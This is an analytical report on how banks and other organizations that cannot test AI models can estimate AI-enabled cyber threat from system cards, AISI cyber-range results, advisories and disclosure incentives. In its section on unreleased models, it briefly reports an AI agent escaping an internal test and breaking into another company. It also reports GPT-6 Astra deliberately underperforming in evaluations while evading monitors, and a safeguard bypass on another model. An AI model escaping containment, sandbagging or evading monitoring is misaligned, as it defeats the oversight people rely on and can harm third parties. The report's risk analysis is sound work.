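# How organizations that cannot test AI models should estimate the threat from them

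## What the organization has to estimate, and from what

To estimate the threat from AI models, an organization has to judge how likely attackers are to harm it with the help of such models, and what the harm would cost. Most of the banks, hospitals and utilities that have to do this did not build the models and cannot test them, so they rely on what others publish: developers' reports on their own models, tests by outside bodies, and government warnings. Most of the public evidence is about hacking.

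On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI explained in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse for hacking. The same day, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* and told organizations to reassess their risk.

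The directors of an invented regional bank, the example bank, have seen the headlines and want the head of security to tell them what they mean for the bank. Neither publication contains the answer. AISI measured what some models did to one simulated network. The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, and singled out networks that fall short of two national security standards. The bank can check whether its network meets those standards, but it can't get a probability of compromise from the NCSC's statement.

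### Capability, threat and risk

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. Threat is what attackers will do with it. Risk is the probability and severity of harm to a particular organization. Headlines tend to conflate the three, and much of estimating is keeping them separate.

OpenAI's highest rating for hacking ability, "Critical", depends only on what a model can do. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The definition leaves out who can use the model and whom they would attack, so the rating would be the same if the example bank had no internet connection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave both of its GPT-6.2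 models this rating but reserves the version with fewer refusals for approved security users.

Threat depends on the attackers, whose aims differ. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, that states want intelligence, disruption or strategic advantage, while criminal groups want money. Some companies spy on competitors, and some individuals attack for notoriety or a cause. A regional bank probably has more to fear from criminals than from spies. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

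In 2026 the threat from AI did not track the capability of the strongest models. Software makers issued security fixes at record rates over the summer, after the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned in June of what frontier AI could do. Yet Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September. In November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but the rise had little to do with the strongest models. According to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were combining freely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. They exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew about, and the NCSC saw no new capability in their tools. An organization that had watched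 only the leading models' test scores would have expected attacks too early and from the wrong models.

The quiet summer is only weak evidence that few attackers were using AI. Attackers do not report which tools they use, and Aldasoro and colleagues caution that breach data are incomplete and show more about the type of incident than about the tools behind it.

Price also does not explain the gap between capability and threat. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack costs $5,000 to $10,000 to run on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest hacking models of last spring, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models they considered. These costs are not directly comparable, because a cheap model may well fail where an expensive one succeeds. But even the higher cost would not deter a gang that expects a large ransom. It matters more whether the gang can get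 a capable model and whether it needs one.

Risk brings in the target. A simple version of the calculation, which allows for one serious attempt a year, is:

expected yearly loss = chance of an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × cost if it succeeds

Suppose two companies each face a 30% chance of a serious attempted attack this year, by the same attackers using the same models. One has few systems on the internet and good backups. An attempt on it would succeed one time in 50, and a successful attack would cost it £2 million, so its expected loss is £12,000. The other runs old, unpatched equipment that its whole business depends on. An attempt on it would succeed one time in five, and a successful attack would cost it £20 million, so its expected loss is £1.2 million. The threat to both companies is the same, but the second company's risk is a hundred times greater because of its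 exposure. Exposure means the features of an organization's own systems and services that determine whether an attack would succeed and what it would cost.

Banks rely on long chains of software and outside suppliers and are closely connected with one another, so an attacker may reach a bank through a payment processor it has never inspected. Banks can also benefit from this dependence. When a software maker uses a new model to find and repair flaws, its customers become safer by doing little more than installing the updates. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A more capable model can therefore lower the risk to an organization that patches quickly while raising it for one that does not.

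An organization also can't estimate the threat from its past losses alone. If the example bank lost nothing to hackers last year, its defenses may have held, or nobody may have tried very hard to break in.

### System cards, third-party evaluations and advisories

In a system card, a developer reports a model's tested capabilities, risks and safeguards. The developer uses it to account for a release, explaining how dangerous it found the model by its own standards and what it did about that. For example, in the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model resists attempts to get round its restrictions much better than earlier models did, and describes a stricter setting for users it considers potentially high-risk. Such a comparison helps in judging whether the new model is safer to offer than the old one, but the bank wants to know how often a determined criminal still gets round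 the restrictions.

A third-party evaluation is a test of a model by a body other than its developer, such as AISI in Britain or a private company. Evaluators aim to measure a model and compare it with others, and they rarely produce a single number. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges against real software and hardware, 30% of medium ones, 39% of hard ones and none in the top tier. It averaged 59% on another set of tests and solved 20 of 22 smaller tasks at least once. Quoting only one of these figures can make the model look formidable or mediocre. Together they help rank GPT-6 Astra against its predecessor, which scored lower on all three sets of tests, but they do not show what share of real banks the model could break into.

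An advisory is a warning or guidance that a government agency or regulator issues to get the organizations it serves or supervises to act. It addresses thousands of organizations at once, with very different systems. In a typical example, New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, advises organizations to "assume that they will be compromised" and to put fewer systems on the internet. This is sensible as an instruction for planning, since an organization that expects a break-in will prepare to detect it and recover from it, but it would make no sense to enter it into a risk estimate as a probability of 100%.

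The documents also rely on one another. For example, the NCSC's post of 1 December draws on AISI's test, so a bank that treats the two as separate confirmations would be counting the same experiment twice.

### Terms that recur in the evidence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time. Testers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules that make different models' results comparable.

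Many hacking benchmarks consist of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the tester plants a flaw in a piece of software and the model has to find and exploit it to retrieve a hidden token. AISI has 95 such tasks in four grades of difficulty, and in spring 2026 the best models passed around 70% of the expert-level ones. The format is cheap and easy to score, but *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on why AISI moved to more elaborate tests, lists its shortcomings as a lack of realism, limited complexity and a poor representation of the monitoring that real defenders do.

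The more elaborate test is the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model or a person attempts an attack of many steps. A range shows whether a model can keep going, recover from a failed step and use what it found on one machine to reach the next. It may not show whether the model could get in from outside, because many tests start with a foothold, meaning access the attacker already has inside the network. Ranges can also be easier to attack than a real company's network. When AISI described its ranges in mid-2026, they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zorz (2026) reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI's harder December network had automated protection but still no people responding to the attack.

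Safeguards are the refusals, monitoring and access limits meant to stop misuse of a model, and they are never complete. OpenAI reports that on its own set of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only refusals. A real attacker can try again after a refusal, but monitoring may catch the attempt, so the 8.5% of requests that Astra did not refuse is not a criminal's chance of success.

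Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it without the developer's safeguards, on hardware the developer cannot monitor. A test of a frontier model with its safeguards off may therefore be weak evidence of what the public can do with that model today, but good evidence of what an equally capable open-weight model would allow later.

Uplift is how much an AI model improves an attacker's results over what the attacker could do without it. Measuring it requires comparing how similar people perform the same task with and without the model. A range test in which the model works alone does not include that comparison, and AISI did not measure in December how much the models would help a human attacker. Uplift also varies with the person. A model that turns a beginner into a competent intruder may only save an expert some time, so a bank that already faces experts would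 mainly notice more attacks.

### What it means to lack evaluation capacity

An organization without evaluation capacity lacks at least one of the three things it needs to run such tests itself, and usually all three. The first is access to the strongest models with their safeguards off. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and a model with its safeguards on will refuse much of what a tester needs to ask. The second is specialists who can set up a fair test and tell a model's real limits from the effects of a badly written prompt. The third is a realistic copy of its own network to attack, because testing a model on the live network could interrupt the organization's services. Building a test network is slow even for a government institute. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI needed five months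 to design, build and secure its December network, with help from a security company and a design review by the NCSC.

Many organizations fall somewhere in between. A bank may have a security team that scans its public website and published code with a generally available model, or it may pay a contractor to do so. These scans are useful because they can find flaws in the bank's own systems, which no system card covers. But a clean scan shows only that one team, using one model with its safeguards on, found nothing. An attacker with a stronger or less restricted model might do better. Scanning also creates work, so a small team that already has a backlog of known flaws gains little from finding more. In May 2026 the NCSC warned that finding flaws does not by itself make an organization more secure and can make matters worse where nobody has a process for dealing with them, according to Digital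 Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

### The steps of the task

The example bank's directors need an estimate of how likely an attack that uses AI is to cause serious harm in a stated period, such as the next twelve months, and how much it would cost. They also need to know how far the latest news should change the bank's existing figures. Working this out takes seven steps.

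1. Record the capability claim, meaning the statement that a model can do a stated task under stated conditions. A one-page claim record holds the claim, the test conditions and whatever is missing.
2. Trace the claim to the test or observation it came from.
3. Decide how far to believe it.
4. Judge when the attackers whom the organization actually faces will have the capability. The delay after its first appearance in a leading model is the access lag.
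5. Combine the result with the organization's exposure to estimate the probability and cost of harm.
6. Choose what to do, and by when.
7. Compare the estimate with what happens, and correct it.

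## Who knows what, and what each party has reason to say

The example bank knows its own systems, but it needs information from three other parties. Developers know their models, evaluators know their tests, and government agencies know about attacks on many organizations. All four parties have reasons to publish some of what they know and withhold the rest. Before relying on a claim, the bank has to consider who made it, what they could see, and what they stood to gain.

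### What each party can see

Developers know most about what the models can do, including models they have not released, and they see some of the misuse. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes Anthropic's study of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the second. No outsider could have compiled those figures, but they cover only people whom Anthropic caught misusing its models, so they leave out criminals who run open-weight models.

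Evaluators know how they ran their tests and where the models failed, but they depend on developers for the models and may not get the version in use. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found that some tests of Claude Mythos Preview had used an early version, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. People who concluded from the early results that Mythos Preview was nothing special were right only about the early version.

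Agencies receive incident reports from many organizations and hold intelligence they can't publish, so they can spot patterns that no single bank would recognize. But they miss attacks that victims never noticed or chose not to report. Outsiders often get an agency's conclusion without the evidence, and a regional bank should not expect to get the evidence in writing when even a model's developer may not. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two strongest models, and the letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

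Only the bank knows how quickly it installs updates, which old systems its business depends on and whether its backups work. It has good reason to keep this secret, since a list of its weaknesses would help attackers. So no developer or agency can finish the estimate for the bank.

### The market for lemons

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose half the used cars for sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad ("lemons") and worth $4,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart will offer about $7,000, the average. Owners who want at least $8,000 for a good car will refuse. Once they leave the market, only bad cars remain, and the price falls to $4,000. Good cars go unsold, even though buyers would have paid $9,000 for one and owners would have accepted.

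One developer may spend weeks searching for the limits of what its model can do, while another runs only a few standard tests. Both then report in their system cards that their models can't break into a well-defended network. If readers can't tell which developer tested carefully, they will place the same moderate trust in both reports. The careful developer gets no credit for its extra testing and has less reason to do it next time.

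The comparison is inexact because developers also test models for their own purposes and would do some of this work even if nobody believed the results. Readers can also reward careful work by looking for details that a careless tester could not supply, such as the number of attempts the model had at each task and the amount of computing power it used.

### Reading silence

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately reached a more hopeful conclusion. If sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost, buyers should treat silence as a sign of low quality, which pushes nearly every seller to disclose it.

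Suppose five developers have safeguards that fail against 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of attempts at misuse. Each can publish proof of its own figure. Readers know the five figures but not which developer has which. If all five stay silent, readers assume each is at the average, 30%. The developers at 10% and 20% look worse than they are, so they publish. The silent ones now average 40%, so the developer at 30% publishes too. That leaves an average of 45%, which gives the developer at 40% a reason to publish. Only the developer at 50% is still silent, so readers can infer its figure. Economists call this unravelling.

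The same reasoning applies when a developer drops a test that it included in all its earlier system cards. If its rivals still publish results on that test, a reader has some reason to suspect that the missing score was embarrassing.

But unravelling requires developers to prove their figures, and readers can't rerun most of the tests in a system card. If the developer at 40% could write "20%", publishing a figure would no longer distinguish the better developers.

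Unravelling also stalls when silence can have an innocent explanation. Suppose there are many developers, spread evenly over the same five figures, and half of those at each figure can't publish for security reasons, but readers don't know which half. The developers at 10%, 20% and 30% still publish if they can, while all those at 40% and 50% keep quiet. The silent group then averages about 34%, so a developer at 50% looks much better if it doesn't publish.

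Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. Over 99% of all the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. But a developer that was exaggerating could give the same reason, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that the secrecy made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

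Carlini and colleagues offered some evidence in place of the details. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model had. Anthropic sent them the flaws it considered most severe, so the result may not hold for the thousands they had not seen. Carlini and colleagues also published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the documents describing particular flaws. They promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever maintains the software. Anyone can then check the document against its fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic has not rewritten it. These checks will eventually confirm individual findings, but not the total. A month after the launch, Anthropic and its partners put the number of serious flaws above 10,000, and The Decoder reported that they still could not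 describe most of them.

### Cheap talk

Some claims can never be checked, including most statements about how dangerous a model is overall. Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things, though it gets vaguer as their interests diverge.

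Suppose a model's danger is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The bank wants its response to match the true figure. The developer wants the response to be 10 points higher, perhaps because worried customers buy more security products. If the bank believed exact figures, a developer whose model rated 50 would report 60. The bank knows this, so it can't trust exact figures.

The developer can credibly convey only whether the danger is below or above 30. The bank then responds at the midpoint of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A developer whose model rates exactly 30 wants a response of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. It does better saying "low" if its model rates below 30 and "high" if its model rates above 30. If the developer wanted a response 25 or more points above the actual danger, the bank could learn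 nothing from what it said.

Carlini and colleagues called Mythos Preview "a watershed moment for security". The bank can reasonably take this to mean that the model is much more capable than its predecessors, but nothing more exact.

A claim deserves more weight when the developer gives something up by acting on it. In September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for hacking ability, after slowing the model's release to add safety measures. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company restricted the strongest hacking features to a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work. A company that only wanted attention could have announced the rating without slowing the release.

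### Incentives to alarm and to reassure

The cheap-talk example assumes that the bank knows whether the developer would rather overstate or understate the threat. Real developers have reasons to do both. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. An alarming claim about a model's hacking ability advertises a powerful product, but it can bring regulation, delay or a ban. Developers may even have reason to want their models to score badly. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that companies could "game" benchmarks to get around regulation.

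Critics have mostly accused Anthropic of raising too much alarm. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times analysis, quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who criticized the "ridiculous fear-mongering" of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who sells a competing product, called the warnings about Mythos "incredible marketing". Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, summed up the pattern as "scare, hype, release". He traced it to 2019, when OpenAI staff who later moved to Anthropic helped announce that an early language model was too dangerous to release.

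Crisanto and colleagues repeat the accusation in a footnote, along with the Financial Times' word counts. In its 2026 communications, Anthropic used "risk" 336 times, "safeguard" 121 times and "vulnerability" 128 times. OpenAI used them 30, 33 and 10 times. The gap remains after adjusting for the length of each company's communications. About five in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 at OpenAI.

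The counts show that Anthropic talks about danger more than OpenAI does, but they can't show that it exaggerates, because a company that publishes long reports on software flaws will often use the word "vulnerability". The same analysis found that Anthropic's use of such language had roughly halved since 2023, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it was sounding more alarmed to win customers. In August, Amodei denied that he had been too negative. According to Fortune (2026), he pointed to essays that gave risks and benefits equal space, and said social media clips made him sound gloomier than he was.

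Epoch AI's review is better evidence on whether Anthropic exaggerated. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on benchmarks that mostly test whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw. Anthropic's warning therefore had substance, but the number of flaws it reported depended partly on how hard people searched.

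In June David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the US government, made the opposite charge against Anthropic. He said that a trusted partner had found a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the company's public model, and that Anthropic had played down the concern. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. The two accusations could both be true, because a developer gains by making its model sound powerful and its safeguards sound strong. A reader should therefore expect developers to exaggerate both, and should judge each claim separately.

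Evaluators and agencies have incentives too. An evaluator that needs early access to a developer's next model has reason to stay on good terms with the developer, but also to publicize dramatic results, which show that its tests matter. An agency that fails to warn of an attack will probably take some of the blame, while the organizations that follow its advice bear the burden of unnecessary precautions. Its advisories are therefore likely to err on the side of caution.

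Security companies profit from concern about attacks. Crisanto and colleagues repeat a forecast by one of them, CrowdStrike, that more software flaws will become known in six months than in the previous 30 years. CrowdStrike may be right, but the bank should look for support for the forecast from someone who does not sell protection.

### Unequal access

Some organizations can try the strongest models themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco among the partners. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare.

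Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organizations whose software would cause a catastrophe if an attacker compromised it. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Few regional banks or individual hospitals would meet that standard. Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

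OpenAI selects users by identity through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026. Security professionals whom it verifies get fewer refusals. In May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber for selected organizations that protect critical infrastructure. Crisanto and colleagues note that OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5. Approved users therefore learn what a model will do for someone who has got past its refusals, which the example bank can only estimate.

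Glasswing partners also learn how a model performs against their own software. Cloudflare reported that Mythos Preview found about 2,000 bugs in its systems, around 400 of them serious. Other organizations get such results late and secondhand, if at all. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority has encouraged organizations with early access to share what they learn with their peers. A smaller bank can also ask its main software suppliers whether they have access and what they have fixed as a result.

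Access also depends on nationality. The US order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) also reported. The government later let about 100 vetted American organizations, including banks, use Mythos 5 again. Foreign users had to wait until 1 July, after Anthropic added a new safeguard. A bank outside the United States that used these models for security testing would have been without them for almost three weeks, while criminals using open-weight models were unaffected. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that talk of a "trusted partners" scheme for only certain countries will increase fears of a security gap between those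 with access and those without.

### Unreleased models

Even trusted partners see only the models that developers choose to share. The public first learned of Mythos in March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft of Anthropic's announcement. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company's safety policy required it to publish an analysis of the model's risks while the model was still in internal use.

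In August Anthropic disclosed another unreleased model, called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was using it heavily for coding and other internal work and had no plans to release it. Anthropic described a "noticeable improvement" on many tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos had brought.

By November the gap between public and internal models appeared to be much wider. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely. Some people at the companies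 wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back.

Stronger unreleased models certainly exist, since Anthropic has described one and OpenAI has acknowledged another. It is harder to judge how much stronger they are, because the sources are anonymous and Mills gives no test results for hacking. Employees who want their companies to slow down have a reason to sound alarmed, but they also risk their jobs by talking, which makes their account more credible than if they had nothing to lose.

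For the example bank, an unreleased model is mainly a warning about the future, because criminals can't use it unless they steal it or gain access to the developer's systems. The one exception is when a developer loses control of its own model. In July 2026, an AI agent using GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model escaped from an internal OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test.

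The bank should not treat the best score in any published system card as the limit of what models can do. Developers usually publish a system card only when they release a model, so if they start to keep their strongest models for internal use, outsiders will learn even less about them unless new rules require disclosure.

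## Reading a system card or an outside evaluation

A test score means little without the test conditions, so the claim record puts both on one page. The example bank's head of security fills in a record for each claim that might change the bank's estimate, and writes "not stated" for any missing condition, because people reading the record would soon mistake a guess for a fact.

The record below covers the test that made headlines in December. AISI built a cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and had three OpenAI models attack it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, and Zorz, Thesis9 and Constantin reported the details. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and testers count them to measure how much work the model did.

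| Field | Entry for Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can take control of part of a hardened company network without human help |
| Model version | GPT-6.2 Astra (a pre-release version, tested 10–13 November 2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Safeguards | Off |
| Tools and computing budget | A Linux machine with security-testing tools; no internet access; median of 73.1 million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra |
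| Starting access | A connection to the network but no login details; a setup error also opened protected internal systems |
| Defenders | Automated protection on the machines; nobody watching or responding |
| Target | A small Windows network with many standard defenses and no planted route in |
| Runs and successes | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed, with one more cut short by an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |
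| Definition of success | Recovering the credential that controls the research division's Windows systems |
| Time and cost | GPT-6.2 Astra: median 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra: median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| Who ran the test | AISI, which built the range with the security company SpecterOps; the NCSC helped review its design |
| Not stated or not measured | Success from outside the network, against human defenders or with safeguards on; uplift to a human attacker; results for other developers' models |

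### The model and its resources

A model's name may not identify which version the testers ran. In spring 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimated would take human experts around 20 hours, according to The Decoder. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. In April, the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and failed to complete Cooling Tower. A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version under the same name had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A record that lists the model only as "Mythos Preview" could refer to either version.

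Different models can also have similar names. The Sol model that failed on Zero Energy was GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, not GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November. That month, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced another model, built for security research, that is easy to confuse with GPT-6 Astra.

A test run with safeguards off measures what the model can do, and turning them on shows how much of that a particular user can get. Some results fall between the two, such as the hacking scores OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. Those scores reflect Daybreak Blue, an access scheme for defensive security work, not the settings ordinary customers get.

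The computing budget matters most when a model fails. AISI capped its spring range tests at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. According to The Decoder, older models stopped making progress early on The Last Ones, while the newest ones improved rapidly after the first million tokens. A tester who stopped every model at a million tokens would have missed much of the difference between them.

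How much a model is told about its task also affects its results. *RangeFactory* (2026), which presents 1,148 simulated networks for testing models, found that models succeeded more often when they had more information. AISI gave the models it tested on Zero Energy only their objective, so hints do not explain their success.

Because of these limits, a success is firmer evidence than a failure, since a model that fails might have succeeded with a larger budget or better tools. Thesis9 notes AISI's caveat that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. A model may also fail on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors catching it. AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", but that floor holds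 only for the conditions of the test, some of which helped the models.

### The target and its defenders

AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of Zero Energy, but an error in the router's setup let them reach internal systems without first taking over the outward-facing machines. The result therefore resembles what an attacker could do after using a malicious email to gain control of one machine inside the company. It can't show how often the models would have succeeded without the error. AISI plans to test the next version of the range with starting points both outside and inside the network.

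The error may have mattered less than it first appears. *RangeFactory* found that models had trouble sustaining an attack after the first foothold, but both Astra models sustained theirs every time. However, the networks in that study consist of known flaws arranged in a fixed sequence, so a different stage may be the hardest on a network where the model has to find its own route.

The absence of defenders probably helped the models more. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company network of 13 machines. Without a defender, it took over 11 machines in a little over four hours. When another copy of Opus 4.6 defended the network, the attacker needed about twelve hours and took over six machines, though it still won. When a different model, alias2-mini, defended, the attacker took over 11 machines in under five hours. In another scenario, the defender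 contained the attacker completely.

Each of these results comes from a single run, and in an earlier undefended run the attacker reached only six machines because some of the others crashed. The exact numbers therefore mean little, but the contrast between the two defenders is a reason to record who the defenders were and what they could do, not just that they were present.

On the tests in Irregular's September assessment, GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, succeeding 100% of the time against Sol's 85%. It was about as good at evading detection, with a success rate of 52% against 51%. Zero Energy did not test evasion, because there was nobody to detect the model.

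The target field should record specific defenses and gaps, not just the word "hardened". Zero Energy had separate Windows domains for its corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. But its machines had no security updates from September 2026 onwards. Zorz also reports that AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login details, because they didn't work well inside the simulation.

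The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment. A larger network gives an attacker more ways in but also more to search. The example bank has cloud services, 600 employees and a payments system from 2009, so the head of security notes these differences without assuming they make the bank easier or harder to attack overall.

Testers' difficulty grades can mislead. Irregular groups its challenges by predicted difficulty, but GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher on the hard challenges (17%) than on the easy ones (14%). Either the predictions were poor or different things were difficult for the models than the testers expected.

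### How much a few runs can show

A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs may still fail in others. If its true success rate were 90%, it would have a 28% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28). The chance would be 7% at a true rate of 80%, and about one in 4,000 at 50%.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. For a perfect score, the lower limit is the rate at which a perfect score would occur only 2.5% of the time:

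lower limit = 0.025^(1/n), where n is the number of runs

For 12 runs, the lower limit is about 74% and the upper limit is 100%. AISI would have needed 36 successes in a row to raise the lower limit to 90%.

When a model succeeds in some trials and fails in others, the reader needs to calculate both ends of the interval. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the lower limit is 7%, because a model with that true success rate would get three or more successes only about 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is 65%, because at that rate three or fewer successes would be equally rare. Most statistics software can calculate these limits as the "exact" or "Clopper–Pearson" interval.

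| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

Many of the differences between models reported in the press are small compared with these intervals. gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, with GPT-5.5 succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. A later article, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, gave GPT-5.5's score as 3 of 10. The discrepancy hardly matters, since the intervals for 2 of 10 and 3 of 10 are nearly the same. But ten runs each are also too few to establish that the models were equal, since one could easily have been twice as likely to succeed as the other.

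Even Mythos Preview's improvement from 3 successes to 6 could have been luck. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty runs, the newer version would have had six or more about 18% of the time. The case for a real improvement is stronger because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

Excluded runs are worth checking. AISI excluded GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run because an infrastructure fault ended it, which is reasonable if the fault was unrelated to the model's performance. Counting that run as a failure would lower the bottom of the interval from 72% to 62%. A score is much harder to trust if the tester excluded many runs or did not explain the exclusions.

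A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation between repeated attempts under the same conditions. AISI ran all 12 attacks on one network, so the interval doesn't account for differences between networks. The 74% is therefore not a minimum for the model's chance of success against the example bank.

### What counts as success, and what it costs

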